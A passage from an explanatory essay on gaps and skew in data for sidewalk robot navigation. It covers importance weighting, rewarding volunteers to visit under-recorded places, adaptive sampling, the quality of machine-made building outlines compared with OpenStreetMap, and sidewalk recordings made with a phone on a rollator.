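0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

The model now predicts "no sidewalk" in both districts. The weights are correct for the mix of scenes, but they give the faulty labels more influence. A developer should therefore check the labels in a neglected district before giving its photographs more weight.

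### Places with no records

Weighting can't help with a kind of scene that is missing from the training data, because q(x) is then zero and the weight p(x) ÷ q(x) is undefined.

A target group fails in a similar way, because a region without any bird records has no records to divide. A model that uses effort proxies can still produce a number for such a place by extending the patterns it found elsewhere. Phillips and colleagues advise strong caution about predictions in unsampled areas, especially where conditions lie outside the sampled range. *Modelling the distribution of the tick Ixodes ricinus in England and Wales* combines random and target-group background points, so the model has some information about conditions in places without tick reports. The random points don't show whether ticks live in those places, so new observations are needed to find out.

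### Sending people to neglected places

Organisers can reward volunteers for going where they otherwise wouldn't. *Avicaching* (Xue, Davies and colleagues, 2016) describes a trial of this with eBird users in two counties of New York State. Birdwatchers earned points by submitting checklists from under-recorded locations. To set the points, the researchers estimated how birdwatchers weigh rewards against their usual preferences, then searched for the rewards that would spread visits most evenly. The game drew birdwatchers into neglected areas.

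The points rewarded visits rather than sightings of rare birds. This matters because a mapping game that awarded points for each new crossing would send people to streets with many crossings. A better game would award points for checking a street, even if it had no crossings. Rewards can also create a new skew, as they did in Pokémon Go. Points don't give people free time or bus fare, so a game may still miss the districts that are hardest to reach.

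In adaptive sampling, gaps in the existing data determine where to collect next. In the example with 900 urban and 100 rural photographs, adding 100 urban photographs would raise the effective sample size from 360 to 364, while adding 100 rural ones would raise it to about 655.

A developer could rank streets for photographing by how much they differ from the training images, but that rule alone might favor streets that robots will never use. Multiplying each street's difference score by its expected number of robot trips would fix this. Ranking by the model's uncertainty is riskier, because a model trained on data with missing labels can assign low uncertainty to wrong predictions. The developer should also photograph some streets chosen at random, which can reveal errors that neither ranking would predict.

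Professionals can collect some of the missing data. Pocock and colleagues suggest estimating the chance that volunteers will detect an invasive species in each area, then sending professionals where that chance is low. A delivery company could do the same, sending its own staff to streets that mappers rarely visit.

### Machine-made building footprints

Like remote volunteers in humanitarian mapping, software can fill some gaps without anyone visiting the area. Google and Microsoft have published building outlines that AI models extracted from aerial and satellite images. *Evaluating the Quality of Open Building Datasets for Mapping Urban Inequality* (Okyere, Lu and Brunn, 2025) compared these outlines with OSM in five cities. The table shows Microsoft's data, except for Berlin, where the data combine both companies' outlines. The last column shows how well the matched outlines overlap, measured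 by IoU, as in the tests of Mapper.

| City | Buildings in OSM | Machine-made outlines | OSM buildings with a match | Average IoU of matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Houston | 791,895 | 1,363,472 | 89% | 84% |
| Berlin | 499,530 | 362,174 | 45% | 68% |
| Accra | 292,038 | 1,316,415 | 46% | 56% |
| Nairobi | 500,238 | 325,532 | 25% | 52% |
| Caracas | 12,395 | 179,303 | 41% | 46% |

Okyere and colleagues conclude that the machine-made data fit structured cities such as Houston and Berlin better than cities with many informal settlements. The IoU column supports this, but the software found about the same share of OSM's buildings in Berlin as in Accra or Caracas. Different ways of drawing buildings may explain Berlin's low figure. An OSM building had to cover more than half of a machine-made outline to count as a match, so a machine-made outline around a whole row of houses could match at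 most one of them.

OSM is also a poor reference in some of these cities. In Caracas, Google's data contain 387,049 buildings, about 31 times as many as OSM. About 96% of them have no match in OSM, and most of these are presumably real buildings that volunteers haven't drawn. Google's average IoU in Caracas is only 27%, but nearly a quarter of the OSM buildings there overlap several of Google's outlines, so some of the disagreement may be about where one building ends and the next begins. Comparing both data sets with a few hundred buildings drawn by hand from recent images would show how much of the disagreement is machine error.

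The outlines would add much to the map of Caracas but perhaps less to that of Nairobi, where OSM has more buildings than Microsoft. A robot that locates itself by matching buildings could benefit, although the corners of matched buildings were typically 1.2 to 1.4 metres apart, about the width of a narrow sidewalk. The outlines contain no crossings, kerbs or steps. Detectors can also be more accurate in some places than in others, and Okyere and colleagues cite earlier work in which building detection was more accurate in Paris than in Khartoum.

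### Recording sidewalks with a rollator

Somebody usually has to visit a sidewalk to collect data on the sidewalk itself. Taking a robot is expensive, and people on foot often use stairs and kerbs that a wheeled robot can't. *Universal Navigation Interface* (Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a phone attached to a rollator, a walking frame with four wheels. The equipment costs about $250 plus the phone. Because the operator has to keep all four wheels on the ground, the recordings follow ramps and dropped kerbs.

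Six people recorded video over 37.2 kilometres in Boston, New York City and Worcester, Massachusetts, between April and August 2026. Software reconstructed their paths from the video and used the phone's depth sensor to convert them to metres. The team then trained three existing navigation models further on these paths. The models' errors in predicting the operator's path fell by 17.4% to 24.8% on seven outings kept out of training.

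Those test outings came from the same collection as the training data and may have included some of the same streets. One of the models, ViNT, improved on two of four data sets from other sources, though one of those two had only four test paths. On a third, it predicted directions better but positions slightly worse, and on the fourth it got worse on every measure. New recordings can therefore improve accuracy in places like those where people made them and reduce it elsewhere.

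The team also tested ViNT on a powered wheelchair, with four locations for each task:

| Task | Original model | After training on rollator data |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before a kerb without a ramp | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Stop before stairs | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Cross a dropped kerb | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

This is encouraging, but each model had only 12 trials, all near the researchers' campus. The trials do not show how the wheelchair would perform in a district unlike the training streets.

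Another experiment shows how much a small amount of relevant data can matter. The recordings include pauses, such as waiting at a crossing, which made up 5.7% of the training examples. When the team removed these pauses, the error during pauses was 68% higher than when they removed the same number of random examples. The error while moving hardly changed. The team removed the pauses deliberately, so the missing examples caused the difference. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test by removing one type of street.

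Recording with a rollator doesn't by itself remove the access skew, because the operators still chose where to walk and took another route when steps blocked the way. But filling a known gap is manageable. At the team's average speed of about 3.4 kilometres an hour, one person could record both sidewalks of 25 kilometres of streets in roughly 15 hours, plus the time to get there.
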